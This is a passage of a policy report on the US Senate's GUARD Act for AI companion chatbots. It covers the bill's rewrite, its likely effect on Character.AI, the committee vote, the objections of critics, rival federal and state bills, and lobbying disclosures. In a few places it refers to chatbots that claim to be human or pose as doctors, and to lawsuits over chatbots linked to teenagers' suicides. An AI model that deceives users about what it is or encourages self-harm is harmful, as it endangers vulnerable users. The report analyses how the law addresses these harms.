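| Provision | Version of October 2025 | Version reported in May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts and age checks | All chatbots | AI companions only |
| Definition of a companion | Human-like chatbot designed to encourage or facilitate simulated friendship, emotional interaction or therapy | Chatbot that simulates a sustained relationship or emotional interaction and meets one of the two further tests |
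| Proof of adulthood | Government ID or another reliable method | Also bank, device or app-store records based on ID |
| Notice that the chatbot is not human | Start of each conversation and every 30 minutes | Start of each conversation |
| Suicide and violence offence | Encouraging, promoting or coercing such acts, whatever the user's age | Soliciting, inducing or coercing minors |
| Maximum fine or civil penalty | $100,000 | $250,000 |

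The rewrite made the bill much narrower but raised the penalties. It also dropped the Attorney General's special subpoena power and barred regulations that add requirements the Act does not expressly authorise.

### What it would have required of Character.AI

Character.AI's main product closely matches the bill's second test for a companion. Under the bill, presenting a fictional character is one of the things that can make a chatbot a companion, yet the company usually defends itself by saying that its characters are fictional.

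Ending open-ended chat for minors would therefore have met only some of the bill's requirements. The company would still have had to freeze adult users' accounts and check their ages. Some of those users would probably have left rather than prove their identity, a serious problem for a company already losing money.

The company's own age-estimation tools might have reduced the burden. The bill allows any "commercially reasonable method" that can determine whether someone is an adult, but the overall process must do so with "reasonable certainty". The bill doesn't specify whether an age estimate based on how someone uses the app would qualify.

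It is also unclear whether the ban would cover the features that minors kept. These included video and role-play as well as Stories, according to Particle.news' *Senate Bill Targets AI Companions for Minors*. A story in which the user picks from set options might not count as a chatbot. If a teenager could type freely to a recurring character that responded with affection, the ban would probably apply.

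Adults' chats would have changed too. A character written as a human could no longer have claimed to be human if the user asked. A character posing as a doctor, the subject of Pennsylvania's lawsuit, would have broken the rules even with a warning on the screen.

The civil penalties could have ruined the company. Twenty-one at the maximum would have roughly equalled its best month of revenue, and the bill does not specify whether failing to check 1,000 users would count as one violation or 1,000.

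Still, these costs didn't cause the bankruptcy. The Act would take effect 180 days after becoming law. Even if it had become law on 30 April 2026, the day of the committee vote, its duties would have begun on 27 October, 15 days after the company filed for bankruptcy.

The Act's rules would matter more to a new owner. The Act would require whoever runs the app to ban users under 18. It would also forbid passing age-check data, though not chat histories, to another company, so a later buyer might have to check every user's age again.

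### The committee vote

The committee approved the bill 22–0, with all 12 Republicans and 10 Democrats in favour, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Results of Executive Business Meeting* (2026). Members adopted Hawley's rewrite without objection.

According to the Tech Oversight Project (2026), which supports the bill, more than 400 parents had written a letter urging action, and Garcia attended the vote with Maria Raine, Adam's mother. Axios' *Grieving parents push Congress to crack down on AI chatbots* (2026) reports that the letter also went to Senators Ted Cruz and Maria Cantwell, who lead the Commerce Committee. Cruz had introduced a rival chatbot bill days earlier.

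### The arguments over the bill

The sponsors' main argument is that companies won't protect children unless the law makes them. Blumenthal told the committee, "I'm done with 'trust us'". The Tech Oversight Project noted that companies like Character.AI were already limiting companion chat for minors. That helps show that a restriction is workable, but Character.AI's bankruptcy makes the company a poor example of how to afford one, even though its ban was not the main cause of the bankruptcy.

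The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, argues that age checks tied to real identities endanger privacy and anonymity. Millions of Americans have no current government ID or account at a major bank, and others may give up a service rather than prove who they are. The bill addresses some of these concerns by limiting what data companies collect and forbidding them to sell it. But those rules can't prevent every leak, and every adult who wants to use an AI companion would have to go through the checks.

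A closely related objection concerns free speech. One critic quoted by Nazzaro said the bill would force any American who wants to use a chatbot to show ID or an equivalent. That description fits the original bill better than the revised one, which requires checks only for companions. Blumenthal predicted that opponents would raise the First Amendment but did not answer the argument in detail. Character Technologies had made a First Amendment argument in Garcia's case, which settled before the courts resolved that issue. The revised bill added a clause preserving the rest of the Act if a court strikes down one part, so the drafters probably expected a challenge.

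Critics also say the bill leaves parents no choice. EFF gives the example of a parent deployed in the military who sets up an AI storyteller for a young child. *The GUARD Act Fails to Guard Kids’ Best Interests on AI Companions* (2026), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, argues that companions can help minors as tutors, coaches or therapists. The Chamber of Progress, a tech trade group, told NBC News that the answer was "balance, not bans". It preferred transparency, limits on manipulative design and reporting when sensitive issues arise. The sponsors' case against self-regulation doesn't really answer the point about parents, since a law could require parental consent instead of imposing a ban.

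Before the vote, critics warned that the ban could keep children from using chatbots for homework or customer service, according to The Record's *Senate Judiciary advances bill that would bar minors from interacting with AI*. Hawley called the bill "targeted, tailored", PYMNTS reported. The rewritten bill supports his description in one respect, because its exclusion for narrow services should cover simple customer-service bots. It is less clear whether the ban would cover general-purpose assistants such as ChatGPT, the product in the Raine case, because many of them respond warmly when users talk about their feelings. The suicide offence would apply to ChatGPT either way.

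### Rival bills and state laws

Other members of Congress preferred parental controls or broader rules for online platforms. This Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so all of these measures have less than a month left.

| Measure | What it would do | Latest step found by 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| GUARD Act | Ban companions for minors and require age checks | Reported to the full Senate on 11 May; no floor vote found |
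| House package (KIDS Act, H.R. 7757) | Set online child-safety rules, with a narrower approach to AI | Passed the House on 29 June |
| Senate Commerce package | Require AI privacy safeguards and family accounts, alongside rules for social media | Four proposals cleared committee on 5 August |
| SAFE KIDS Act (S. 4855) | Set safety, privacy and parental-control rules for chatbots | Unveiled on 23 June |
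| Draft Senate AI bill | Create a duty of care for AI companies and override state AI laws | Under negotiation in September |

The House overwhelmingly approved its children's online safety package (PYMNTS, *House Passes Bipartisan Children’s Online Safety Package, but Senate Divide Clouds Prospects*, 2026), which several senators called "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The main dispute is over whether tech companies must "exercise reasonable care" to prevent harm to minors. Only the Senate package includes that duty (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026).

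The Senate package would also let parents manage a child's use of chatbots through family accounts. Cruz's bill, the CHATBOT Act, takes a similar approach. Parental controls would have been much easier for Character.AI to accept than checking every adult's age. They might also have let the company bring teenagers back to open-ended chat, if it had wanted to. PYMNTS also describes a Youth AI Privacy Act, which would stop companies from training AI models on minors' personal information. That could have affected Character.AI even after it ended open-ended chat for teenagers, because it had years of their past chats.

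The SAFE KIDS Act, by Senators John Curtis and Adam Schiff, is partly a response to children's reliance on chatbots for emotional support (Ripon Advance, *Bipartisan bill to protect children from AI chatbot harm sponsored by Curtis*, 2026). The GUARD Act has a House companion bill, which Representative Blake Moore's office (2026) promoted on the day of the committee vote.

State legislators had introduced nearly 100 chatbot-safety bills by August 2026, according to *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn’t) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* (Ambrose, 2026). Companies complain that they may face rules that differ from state to state. The GUARD Act would keep any state law that protects users at least as well as it does. The draft Senate AI bill described in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) would override state AI laws, but it is unclear whether that would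 include laws protecting children from chatbots.

Tech companies have also been lobbying on the state bills. According to McQue's *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (2026), they have tried to shape the rules to exempt some of their main products.

### Who reported lobbying on the GUARD Act

Blumenthal warned after the vote that the industry would send "armies of lawyers and lobbyists" to fight the bill, but he named no companies. Hawley has also complained of a last-minute industry campaign. The lobbying reports don't show which side each filer took.

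Searching the reports for "GUARD Act" can turn up the wrong bill, because an unrelated House bill, H.R. 2978, has the same short name (FastDemocracy, *GUARD Act*). Searching for the Senate bill's number is safer, and at least four filings from 2026 include it.

| Filer | Date | Names S. 3062 | Names the KIDS Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, identified by address | 20 July | Yes | Yes |
| Pinterest, identified by address | 16 April | Yes | No |
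| Firm employing former Representative Chris Stewart | 8 July | Yes | No |
| American Association for Justice | 20 April | Yes | Yes |
| Internet Works | 20 July | No | Yes |
| Hogan Lovells, for Character Technologies | 15 July | No | No |

Anthropic is the clearest example of an AI company lobbying on S. 3062. Its *Lobbying Report* lists the bill under three issue areas, including consumer safety, on which two lobbyists contacted the House and Senate. Pinterest's *Lobbying Report* lists the bill with the Kids Online Safety Act and a proposal to block state AI laws. Pinterest is a social media company, so it may have been interested in age checks more generally.

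It is unclear who hired the third filer. Its *Lobbying Report* lists S. 3062 but also several bills on advanced chips, which would be an unusual concern for a companion app company.

The American Association for Justice (2026), which represents trial lawyers, also reported lobbying on draft chatbot legislation and on liability for AI. Its members have an interest in whether people can sue AI companies. The group spent $1.48 million on federal lobbying that quarter, but that total also covers dozens of other issues, including asbestos and pesticides.

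The trial lawyers' group is the only trade association among the four, and a chatbot company would not belong to it. Internet Works, a tech trade group, listed the KIDS Act but not the GUARD Act (S. 3062) in its *Lobbying Report*. No evidence has turned up that Character Technologies belonged to a trade group that reported lobbying on the GUARD Act. It could still have belonged to one, because the forms often omit membership.

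Larger tech companies and trade groups may also have lobbied on the GUARD Act. NetChoice, a tech trade group, spent $60,000 on federal lobbying in the second quarter and TechNet spent $440,000, according to Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day*. Meta spent nearly $6 million, or about $66,000 a day, which is more than the $40,000 that Hogan Lovells reported from Character Technologies for the whole quarter. These totals don't show how much was spent on the bill.

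### What the company said about the bill

No public statement by Character Technologies for or against the GUARD Act has turned up. When the senators announced the bill, NBC News published a response from OpenAI, which promised to keep working with parents and policymakers but took no position on the bill. The same article quoted Character Technologies only about the lawsuit over Juliana Peralta's death. The company said it cared "very deeply" about its users' safety and described its safety features.
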